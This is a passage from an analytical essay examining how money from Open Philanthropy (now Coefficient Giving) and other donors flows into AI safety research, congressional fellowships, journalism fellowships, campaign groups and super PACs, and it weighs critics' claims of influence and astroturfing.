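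The New American's *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington* makes a worse mistake, reporting that the Center for AI Safety received a $5.2 billion grant in a single year. Open Philanthropy had given only a little over $4 billion to all causes by late 2025, so the writer almost certainly meant $5.2 million.

### The Shiba Inu gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute a large amount of Shiba Inu, a "meme coin" whose price depended largely on internet enthusiasm. According to Weiss-Blatt, the gift turned a $2.4 million organisation into a $674 million one. The institute converted the tokens into $665 million with the help of FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research.

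Buterin remembers the institute getting a smaller sum for the tokens, roughly $500 million. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), he had expected it to get $10 million to $25 million, but it got far more and turned to political advocacy. His figure may differ from the larger one because one is the tokens' value when the institute received them and the other is what they sold for.

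By Weiss-Blatt's figure, one gift makes up about 40% of the $1.6 billion. The donor had expected it to be worth at most 4% of what it sold for, so he can't have been planning a campaign on that scale. But the institute's leaders decided how to use the money, so critics can reasonably ask them about the advocacy it paid for.

Adding the gift to Open Philanthropy's grants also mixes money received with money given out. Open Philanthropy had already awarded its $780 million to other organisations, whereas the institute could keep much of its $674 million for later. Without the institute, the total falls to about $926 million, and Open Philanthropy's share rises from 49 per cent to 84. Weiss-Blatt's description of Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor, which Fortune quotes, fits the smaller total much better, because the larger one includes Buterin's gift, which is nearly as big as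 Open Philanthropy's grants.

The $926 million is slightly too low as a measure of spending, because the institute has spent part of its reserve. A proper count would add the institute's expenses for each year rather than the value of the tokens. American nonprofits publish annual tax returns that list expenses separately from income and assets.

Pledges cause a similar problem, because a count based on announcements would include grants that nobody received. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reports that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits claimed to have donated $190 million to all causes. The foundation's Future Fund had planned to give another $100 million and hoped to reach $1 billion that year, but the bankruptcy ended these plans. Even some organisations that had received their money were unsure of keeping it. The effect on Weiss-Blatt's total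 can't be large, though, because everything outside Open Philanthropy and the institute comes to only $146 million.

Some money may also be counted twice. The Long-Term Future Fund belongs to EA Funds, which gets a good part of its money from Open Philanthropy, according to the *EA meta funding landscape report*. If Open Philanthropy gives the fund a dollar and the fund passes it on to a researcher, anyone who adds up both funders' grants will count it twice. Weiss-Blatt's notes don't mention a correction for this.

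### What Open Philanthropy's categories contain

Weiss-Blatt reached $780 million by adding up three funding categories: "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". She describes them as different names for funding AI safety groups, which is only partly right.

The total probably excludes most work on pandemics. The list of focus areas on Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) shows biosecurity and pandemic preparedness separately from AI and capacity building. However, all of these areas are under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks". Weiss-Blatt uses a category with the same name, and if it covers more than grants that fitted nowhere else, the total would include some pandemic grants.

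There is no sharp line between funding for AI and funding for pandemics. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a think tank, $5.5 million for research on AI risk and, a month later, $10 million for biosecurity. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes a Politico report that biosecurity overlaps closely with worries about AI helping people to make biological weapons. A total that leaves out biosecurity is therefore too small for some purposes.

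The total includes general movement building. In May 2024 Open Philanthropy classified a $23.2 million grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism as capacity building. The centre supports the whole movement, including members who care mainly about malaria or farm animals. The *EA meta funding landscape report* found that Open Philanthropy gave $299 million to this kind of movement-wide work between 2021 and 2023. Some of that money may be counted in other categories, but the figure shows how large the movement-building component could be.

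Weiss-Blatt would include grants to effective altruist student groups in the total, because she sees the movement's charity work as recruitment for AI. But a student group that spends a grant on dinners about global poverty isn't running an AI campaign, even if two of its members later take jobs in AI safety.

A narrower count uses Open Philanthropy's own figures. It had made $330 million in grants by 2023 and committed another $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, for a total of about $500 million. Adding the $146 million from other funders brings grants for AI risk up to the end of 2024 to roughly $650 million, compared with $926 million if all the movement building is included. These sums are rough because the 2024 figure includes some training and recruitment, and the earlier one may miss grants from late 2023.

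Even the narrow count probably includes the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument in the field over whether this grant made AI more dangerous by helping the company grow.

### Grants in 2025 and 2026

Weiss-Blatt's totals are now out of date and too low. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its AI commitments more than doubled to $351 million in 2025 and are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving therefore expects to commit more in 2026 than the $780 million Weiss-Blatt counted for the whole decade to 2024. Its biosecurity commitments, which it counts separately, have grown from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

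Many grants run for several years, so the amount committed in a year differs from the amount spent that year. Redwood Research's new grant is more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI's progress, will get $68 million over three. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving has also sped up its approvals, and a typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the employee who investigated it.

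AI used to be a minor part of Coefficient Giving's work. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the donor directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so AI took about a third. Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) reports that it expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for AI. Global health funding is growing too, and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes a new pledge from Coefficient Giving. But Zachary Robinson's reply that health has received much more money than AI describes the past better than it does 2026.

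The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates what each of the main funders gives for AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
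| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Several of these figures are guesses. The bulletin estimates Longview's figure by doubling the total for the first half of 2026, and bases the OpenAI Foundation's on $130 million in announced grants and a plan to spend $1 billion on all causes. Its figure of $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is $49 million higher than Coefficient Giving's own, presumably because the two cover different categories. Some money also appears in more than one row.

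Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mostly funds academics and spends more of its AI money on making AI useful than on making it safe. Governments also pay for some safety work. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. Public and private money can be hard to separate. Open Philanthropy, for example, provided $5 million of the $20 million for a safety programme at the US National Science Foundation. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

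### What AI company staff may give away

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public. Many of their founders and employees have promised part of their own shares to charity, and will be able to sell them after the companies go public. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile account, puts the value of the promised shares at "well over $100 billion" if the companies go public above their latest valuations.

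Such an estimate is a company's value multiplied by the share of it that likely donors own, and then by the part of that share they will probably give away. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and a weak source, gives a range of $27 billion to $76 billion for Anthropic money linked to effective altruism, at a company value of $380 billion. Private buyers in March 2026 were paying prices that implied a value of about $595 billion, which raises the range to between $42 billion and $119 billion. Both ranges are about 7 to 20 per cent of the company's value. To produce $100 billion by itself, Anthropic would need to be worth $500 billion at 20 per cent, or about $1.4 trillion at 7 per cent.

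Smith reports a larger estimate, from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, of $370 billion in new charitable assets from the two share sales. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, the total would be roughly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation gives but still under 10 per cent of American philanthropy. Her estimate isn't a forecast of AI safety funding, because it covers every cause and may include the OpenAI Foundation's stake. Berger says he has "basically no idea" how much will come, because each donor will decide individually.

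The FTX Future Fund's money also depended on the price of one company, which is a reason not to count the expected money yet. There may also be too few organisations to spend it. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington could use large political donations from AI company staff. If the money does arrive, the biggest donors to AI safety will be people who got rich by building AI, and they will be difficult to describe as outsiders attacking the industry.

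### Comparing grants with what companies spend

Influencing policy costs much less than building data centres. Defenders of AI safety groups sometimes compare the groups' grants with what companies spend on data centres, which makes even $1 billion a year look trivial, but that spending goes on chips, buildings and electricity and doesn't directly persuade anybody. RAND's $5.5 million, which wouldn't buy much of a data centre, can pay for a good deal of research that officials read.

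The relevant comparison for advocacy spending is what AI companies and their investors spend on lobbying, advertising and elections in the same year. Most of the $1.6 billion doesn't belong in that comparison, because the total covers ten years and a large part of it went to research, training or the institute's reserve. Open Philanthropy's grants to the video channels Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations totalled about $11.8 million, or 1.5 per cent of its $780 million. Luke Muehlhauser, who has led its AI policy grants, argues on the effective altruism forum that public argument is a small portion of the work needed (lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes*). He credits most progress to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. Critics could fairly answer that quiet work on laws and export controls is also influence and should be counted.

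The figures for companies are incomplete too. Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the US federal government, but these reports leave out some of what they give to think tanks and spend on advertising. Both sides also use 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors publicly. Even an exact comparison of budgets wouldn't measure influence, because spending can backfire. Leicht writes that conspicuous industry spending has made some candidates avoid talking about AI.

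Research grants should be compared with the companies' own spending on safety research, which they don't report separately. If the leading companies had 100 safety researchers between them in 2024, each costing $500,000 a year, they would have spent $50 million, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. With 400 researchers, they would have spent $200 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed. Staff costs also leave out computing power and access to unreleased models, which companies have and most nonprofits don't. Some of the work also has a commercial purpose, since a chatbot that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. Campos and Schiff conclude that the companies' resources made them far better placed to hire the best people and do the most advanced research.

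### One large donor and many disagreements

One source dominates however the grants are counted. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supplied 84 per cent of the money up to 2024, excluding the institute. Its share of the total in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which includes smaller funders, was nearly three quarters in 2025 and will be a little over half in 2026. Most of its money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, although other donors gave more than $200 million of its 2025 total for all causes. The *AI safety funder bulletin* also notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have supported the field for a long time. AI's new prominence has not yet brought in much money from people newly concerned about its safety.

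A list of several funders can hide how much of the money comes from one of them. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI thanks a "diverse group" of five main supporters, including Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by AI companies. But in September 2025 Coefficient Giving, another of the five, awarded FAR.AI $28.7 million over three years, according to a copy of a grant record on Longterm Wiki (2026). If that grant is part of the $30 million, the other four supporters may have provided very little of it.

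Concentrated funding has drawbacks even if the donor never interferes. In the Politico report *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an AI and biosecurity researcher who thought Washington was taking existential risk for granted would speak only anonymously, for fear of losing funding. Other researchers may stay quiet for the same reason, but grant records don't show how many. Campos and Schiff, who are not hostile to the field, write that Open Philanthropy's money let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels.

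The totals don't show that the organisations act together. Campos and Schiff describe a field that disagrees about whether Anthropic and OpenAI do more good than harm, and about whether to pause AI development or use today's models to make later ones safe. People in the field also disagree about particular laws. In 2026 leading safety groups opposed a draft Great American AI Act that would have strengthened federal oversight but overridden many state laws. Leicht, who also wants AI made safe, liked the draft and complains that the groups have relied too heavily on one strategy. This dispute is evidence of coordination among some groups in Washington and of disagreement in the wider field. To show that a donor directed the strategy, critics would need something like a grant agreement that required a particular position, or messages in which the funder asked for one.

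A funding total is relevant to whether the money could have done more good elsewhere, but it can't show that warnings of an AI catastrophe are false. Weiss-Blatt quotes the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that the $500 million could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria. At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 a life, it would be about 91,000. This is a serious objection to a movement that claims to do the most good, but its strength depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and whether the grants make one less likely.

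## Donor money in government offices, newsrooms and campaign groups

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a programme that pays technology specialists to work in Washington. That is less than half a per cent of the $780 million Weiss-Blatt attributes to Open Philanthropy, but some people in the programme went to work for senators who were writing rules for AI. Donors who worry about AI have also helped fund reporters at major news organisations, organisers of campaign groups and political committees that buy election advertising. These donors may gain influence without telling anybody what to say, because they or their grantees choose who gets paid.

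### Fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the Washington programme. In October 2023 Politico reported, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the institute. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require AI companies to have a licence, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

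Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded and runs Horizon, described its placements in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon alone chooses the fellows, and it gives them about ten weeks of part-time training. Fellows and possible hosts, such as senators, then interview each other, and Horizon pays the salary if both agree to a match. The host decides what the fellow works on. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, and a call on a Rutgers jobs page for the next group offers between $78,000 and more than $190,000.

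Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks from AI. But Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also promised ideological diversity in the document and said that it didn't expect any particular worldview. Candidates could be interested in these risks without believing in them, but people who thought the subject was nonsense probably wouldn't apply, so the first fellows were likely to be more worried about catastrophe than other technologists of their age.

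The pool of fellows doesn't seem uniform or partisan. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in November 2025, counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and apocalyptic arguments about AI.

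Horizon's donors are harder to identify than its fellows, whose names and biographies are on its website. Horizon received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hold money for wealthy people and pass it on at their suggestion. They report their grants but don't have to say who suggested each one, so the public can't tell who gave nearly half the recorded money. Zwetsloot says Horizon refuses money from anyone who appears to want a specific policy outcome, but outsiders can't check this for donors they can't identify.

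Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, defended the arrangement by pointing to other organisations that pay for technology fellows in Congress, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The comparison is fair, since both programmes are older than Horizon. But Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the association.

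### What the fellows changed

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Taken literally, his rule would stop almost any outside donor from paying for an AI expert, because donors who do so usually care about AI policy. The alternative is for Congress to pay for its own experts, which Zwetsloot says he would like too. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of where the fellows come from.

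Politico established that the fellows had access. Two of them attended a Senate forum on AI in September 2023 that was closed to the press and the public, and Open Philanthropy said on a web page that fellows would help with "drafting legislation". But Politico did not show that they changed any bill. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said its fellow dealt mostly with biotechnology. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

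The Washington Examiner found slightly stronger evidence of influence in the office of Jim Banks, a Republican senator. While a Horizon fellow worked for him, his office and Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. He later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many Republicans who are hawkish on China want limits on foreign chip sales anyway, so the sequence of events is weak evidence that the fellow influenced him. Horizon could help settle the question by releasing its matching records, which would let researchers compare the offices that got a fellow with similar offices that asked for one and didn't get one.

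The evidence of influence is better for the think tanks that Open Philanthropy paid directly. In April 2023, the month RAND received its $5.5 million for work on AI risk, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed several people a detailed proposal for licensing AI developers. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the proposal wasn't final and that funders can't affect RAND's conclusions. That autumn Alstott testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". *DC vs. Silicon Valley* credits RAND with a crucial role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told colleagues that its analyses had informed the order and new export controls.

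Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that the licensing plan would protect OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could meet its conditions. Open Philanthropy or its main donor had put money into each of the two. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden those two companies and spare smaller ones. Both may be right, because a threshold that only the leading companies cross costs them money now but would also burden any challenger that later grows to their size. Still, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing by the time Politico's article appeared, which counts against the theory that the network was pushing it on the company's behalf.

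Ted Cruz took up the same complaint in 2024 and named Moskovitz in letters to federal agencies. He objected to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets people from universities and nonprofits work temporarily for the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a case from before Horizon existed. Matheny, then on Biden's staff, hired Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep them.

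Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for his work at the White House. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner also warns that his past ties don't show that donors dictated his opinions.

Industry lobbyists soon had the advantage anyway. A later Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm. By then Ted Lieu, who had once said advanced AI "freaked" him out, was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on it and wanted to know first what the threat was. He introduced his AI Kill Switch Act only after the Hugging Face break-in, so a real incident seems to have influenced him more than years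 of briefings.

Opponents of strict rules don't always reveal their backers either. The Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats to regulate AI lightly, had not disclosed its board. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reports that one member was Simone Coxe, a major Democratic donor with a stake in Nvidia.

### Reporters paid by the Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs a fellowship that covers the salaries of reporters placed in other organisations' newsrooms. For 2026 it offers early-career fellows $60,000 to $80,000 and experienced ones up to $110,000 for a nine-month placement, with a ten-week course before or during it, according to i79 Media's *2026 Tarbell Fellowship for journalists interested in artificial intelligence*. Tarbell also gives established journalists grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual projects.

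Coefficient Giving is Tarbell's largest donor. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported in November 2025 that the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had each given between $100,000 and $1 million. The number of fellows grew from 7 in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and their hosts included Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian and the Los Angeles Times.

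The best-known complaint concerns a Tarbell fellow at NBC News. The fellow's October 2025 article, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025), reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company as part of its court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the demands intimidation. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting itself. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story and a Tarbell donor. NBC then added a note to the article saying so.

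NBC should have included that note from the start, because a reader would want to know that an organisation in the story was helping to fund the reporter's employer. But the connection may have been less direct than it sounds. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes a grant of $150,000 for Tarbell's project grants, not for its fellowships. If the institute gave nothing else, its money didn't go directly into the NBC reporter's salary, but it could still have freed other money to pay it.

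Tarbell says it never assigns stories or suggests angles, and the host newsroom's editors supervise the fellows. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani the same, though not on the record. Newsrooms can also end the arrangement. Semafor, which published Tani's article, had a fellow for several weeks in 2025 and let the fellow go without publishing any of their work.

These rules protect a story once somebody is writing it, but they don't cover the earlier decision about whom to pay. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes this argument about the project grants, and it is the article's best. A panel of judges scores applications and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree, which gives the organisation some editorial power before anybody starts writing. The panel includes well-known independent journalists such as Casey Newton, according to Creative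 Writing News, which makes crude ideological screening unlikely. But the instructions to applicants favour scrutiny of AI. The call in Roush (2026), *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*, is for work that holds AI companies to account, follows the influences on AI policy or examines military use. A reporter with a good story about AI improving cancer scans could try the final category, which covers anything else that helps the public understand AI, but she probably wouldn't feel that the call was meant for her.

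The Dossier's other points are weaker. Its figure of more than $7,600 per article is based on grants that can cover travel, records and other reporting costs as well as the journalist's time, so it can't be read as the journalist's fee alone. The Dossier also claims that readers have no way of knowing that donors made a story possible, but it opens by quoting the line at the bottom of such stories that says Tarbell paid for them. That line doesn't name Moskovitz, so readers who want to know who funds Tarbell have to look up its donors, which it publishes.

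The Washington Examiner tried to measure the effect by reviewing what the 2025 fellows had published. It found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, along with deepfakes, cheating, biased models, chatbots that encourage self-harm and the energy use of data centres. The newspaper gave no counts and didn't compare the fellows with anyone else. Most reporters on the AI beat probably wrote about the same things in 2025, and few of the subjects are specific to effective altruism. A useful review would ask people to rate stories by the fellows and by their colleagues on the same beat without knowing who wrote each one.

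The money more obviously affects how many reporters cover AI. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow a month before announcing large layoffs. Even if every story is fair, a news organisation short of money will cover AI more when somebody else pays for the reporter, and subjects without a donor will get less attention. Tani thinks that fellows have produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but he still advises editors to think twice about taking reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. He asked an expert on media ethics about the arrangement, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined to comment.

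Tani also mentions that the Washington Examiner published a critical article about Tarbell around the time he started asking questions. He seems to be hinting at a coordinated effort by the industry's allies, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

### Humans First

Early in 2026, Humans First described itself as a "nonpartisan social movement" of everyday people. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* reported that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, had incorporated Humans First in California and two months later had set up a companion lobbying organisation. The group's website didn't mention either employee. The Dossier added that the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving.

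The Washington Examiner later confirmed the main point, reporting that Humans First had grown out of a Center for AI Safety project. But neither publication identifies a particular grant to the group. The donor's money may have reached it only through the Center's general budget, or not at all.

The Dossier also alleged that the whole effort was a "censorship vehicle", a claim David Sacks repeated to his followers. It cites no proposal from the group to control what people or chatbots may say. In May 2026 Humans First published a letter, signed by more than 60 Trump supporters including Steve Bannon, that asked the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Whatever its merits, this proposal would license software rather than regulate speech.

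The Dossier traces the recruitment of Joe Allen, a correspondent on Bannon's programme and co-founder of Humans First, to meetings arranged by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. About 90 political and civic leaders attended one of them, in New Orleans in January 2026, and produced a declaration that Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the trade union federation AFL-CIO all signed. But the writer accepts that Bannon and Beck had distrusted Silicon Valley for years, and says the organisers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." If he is right, donors may have paid for the meeting but didn't supply those opinions, which weakens the article's argument.

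The coalition lasted only a few months. In March, dozens of people met in a New York church hall. Allen represented the right, and the organisers included Jeremy Ornstein, formerly of the climate group Sunrise Movement. A month later the group announced that it would work only with conservatives and that its progressive staff would start their own organisation. Its new chair was Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally on 6 January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner that left and right work too differently to share a group. She also said that Moskovitz hadn't given money to the Center for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she arrived, and that she was now raising funds herself.

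The Dossier claimed vindication, arguing that a real movement can't change its ideology over a weekend because the members would revolt. In fact, a coalition of two camps had split, and neither camp had to change its mind. But the decision seems to have come from the top, which is more telling. Neither The Dossier nor the Examiner mentions any vote or consultation of members, and one would expect at least an argument in a movement that belonged to its members.

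### Irreplaceable, and what counts as astroturf

Ornstein reappeared at Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org. It wants AI development paused and placed under public control. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Each organiser would look after about a dozen campuses, seek political partners and run a programme for online creators. At that ratio, Irreplaceable would need at least nine organisers, costing about $18,000 a week.

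Irreplaceable's website names an Education Fund and an Action Fund but no donors. Ornstein also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of a fellowship for AI safety communicators said Irreplaceable came out of the Center. Irreplaceable may be the organisation that the progressive staff of Humans First were going to start, though Protos doesn't say so.

Critics call both groups astroturf, meaning a campaign organised and paid for from above but presented as a spontaneous movement of citizens. Whether the label fits depends on who organised each group, who paid for it and how it presents itself.

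Humans First fits the first of these, a hidden origin, quite well. A visitor to its early website would have believed that ordinary people had started it, but it was started by employees of a well-funded nonprofit. The organisers could have avoided the accusation by saying so in one sentence on the site. Irreplaceable does somewhat better on disclosing its founders, because people in its circle described its origin openly, but worse on disclosing its funding, about which it has published nothing.

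Critics mention payment more than any other feature, but it is the least significant on its own, since trade unions, churches and political parties all employ organisers. Astroturfing involves paying people to pose as unpaid citizens, for instance by hiring a crowd. Irreplaceable advertised its wages in a public job description, and Protos doesn't report that Irreplaceable is paying students to walk out. The label would fit if Irreplaceable paid students, or the creators in its programme, and they didn't disclose it.

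The last feature is whether a group has real members. Humans First filled a church hall with dozens of people and later collected 60 signatures from well-known conservatives, which is evidence of genuine supporters but not of a mass movement. The Dossier claims that before the rebranding, the group's Instagram account consisted almost entirely of people from organisations close to effective altruism. A reasonable test is whether the group could carry on if its first funders left. Kremer says that her group has done so, though she hasn't published a list of her new donors either. For Irreplaceable, the number of students who walk out unpaid will be better evidence than anything on its website.

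Judged by these features, the early Humans First was partly astroturf. Its organisers hid its origin, but many of its supporters already believed what it said. It is hard to say more about Irreplaceable until it names its donors.

The industry's opponents make the same accusation. Tech Oversight's *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem* claims that OpenAI is using astroturfed groups to promote a weak bill on chatbots and children in several states. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, so its claim needs the same evidence about founders, payments and members as claims from The Dossier.

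### From a 501(c)(4) to a super PAC

Election law requires more disclosure than charities or newsrooms customarily give, but it has a well-known gap. A super PAC must publish its donors' names, but one of those donors can be a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which can keep its own donors private. The super PAC's report then names the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors. Americans call money given this way "dark money".

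Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favours AI safeguards, funds three super PACs: the nonpartisan Public First, the Democratic Jobs and Democracy and the Republican Defending Our Values. By spring 2026 it had given them at least $5.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that none of it would "influence federal elections". If Public First Action kept to this condition, the $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whom it has declined to name.

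Even with the earmark, Anthropic's $20 million may have made more federal campaign advertisements possible. Public First Action also has to pay for staff, polling and educational work. Anthropic's money can cover those costs, which leaves the group free to send other donors' money to the super PACs. Anthropic can still truthfully say that its own money didn't buy a federal campaign advertisement. The earmark also doesn't cover state elections.

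Six people gave to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, another Anthropic researcher. The largest individual donor was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending.

He was thinking mainly of Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna. It names all its donors. It also funds Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) behind the influencer videos about China. Build American AI almost certainly has other donors, which it doesn't name. Innovation Council Action, run by the former Trump adviser Taylor Budowich, is another 501(c)(4) and promotes the administration's AI policy.

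| Group | Legal form | Known sources of money in spring 2026 | Must it name its donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | Anthropic, $20 million | No |
| Public First, Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values | Super PACs | Public First Action, at least $5.5 million; six individuals | Yes, but the trail stops at Public First Action |
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and others | Yes |
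| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Leading the Future | No |
| Innovation Council Action | 501(c)(4) | None named | No |

At that point, Public First Action was the only one of the three nonprofits passing money to super PACs, though observers expected Innovation Council Action to create a super PAC. These sums date from before the main campaign, which is when political groups do most of their spending, so they indicate how the money moves but not how much either side spent on the midterms.

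Leading the Future's openness about its donors also has limits. The Brockmans give as private individuals, so OpenAI can say it is staying out of the midterms while its president is one of the biggest spenders in them. Perplexity, an AI company that can't legally spend on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. Viewers can also know who paid for an advertisement without knowing what the donors want. Anyone could look up the donors behind the American Mission advertisement for Chris Gober in Texas, but the advertisement never mentioned AI. Public First Action accuses Leading the Future of saying it wants a national standard while privately fighting all regulation.

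The Bull Moose Project, a group aligned with Trump, calculated that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion in six years. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article that presented this as spending by "doomers", along with a complaint from Build American AI's director about their "huge ecosystem". The blog post calls the newspaper's presentation deceptive. By the Post's own account, only about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the total, went to candidates, dark-money groups and AI safety organisations combined. Much of the rest must have gone to Coefficient Giving's other causes, such as global health.

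These totals don't show how many votes the spending changed. A super PAC could also influence candidates who fear its money or hope for it, and its accounts wouldn't show this. In New York, the main worry was about a super PAC's independence. DREAM NYC had such close ties to Alex Bores's campaign for Congress that a watchdog group raised the possibility of illegal coordination.

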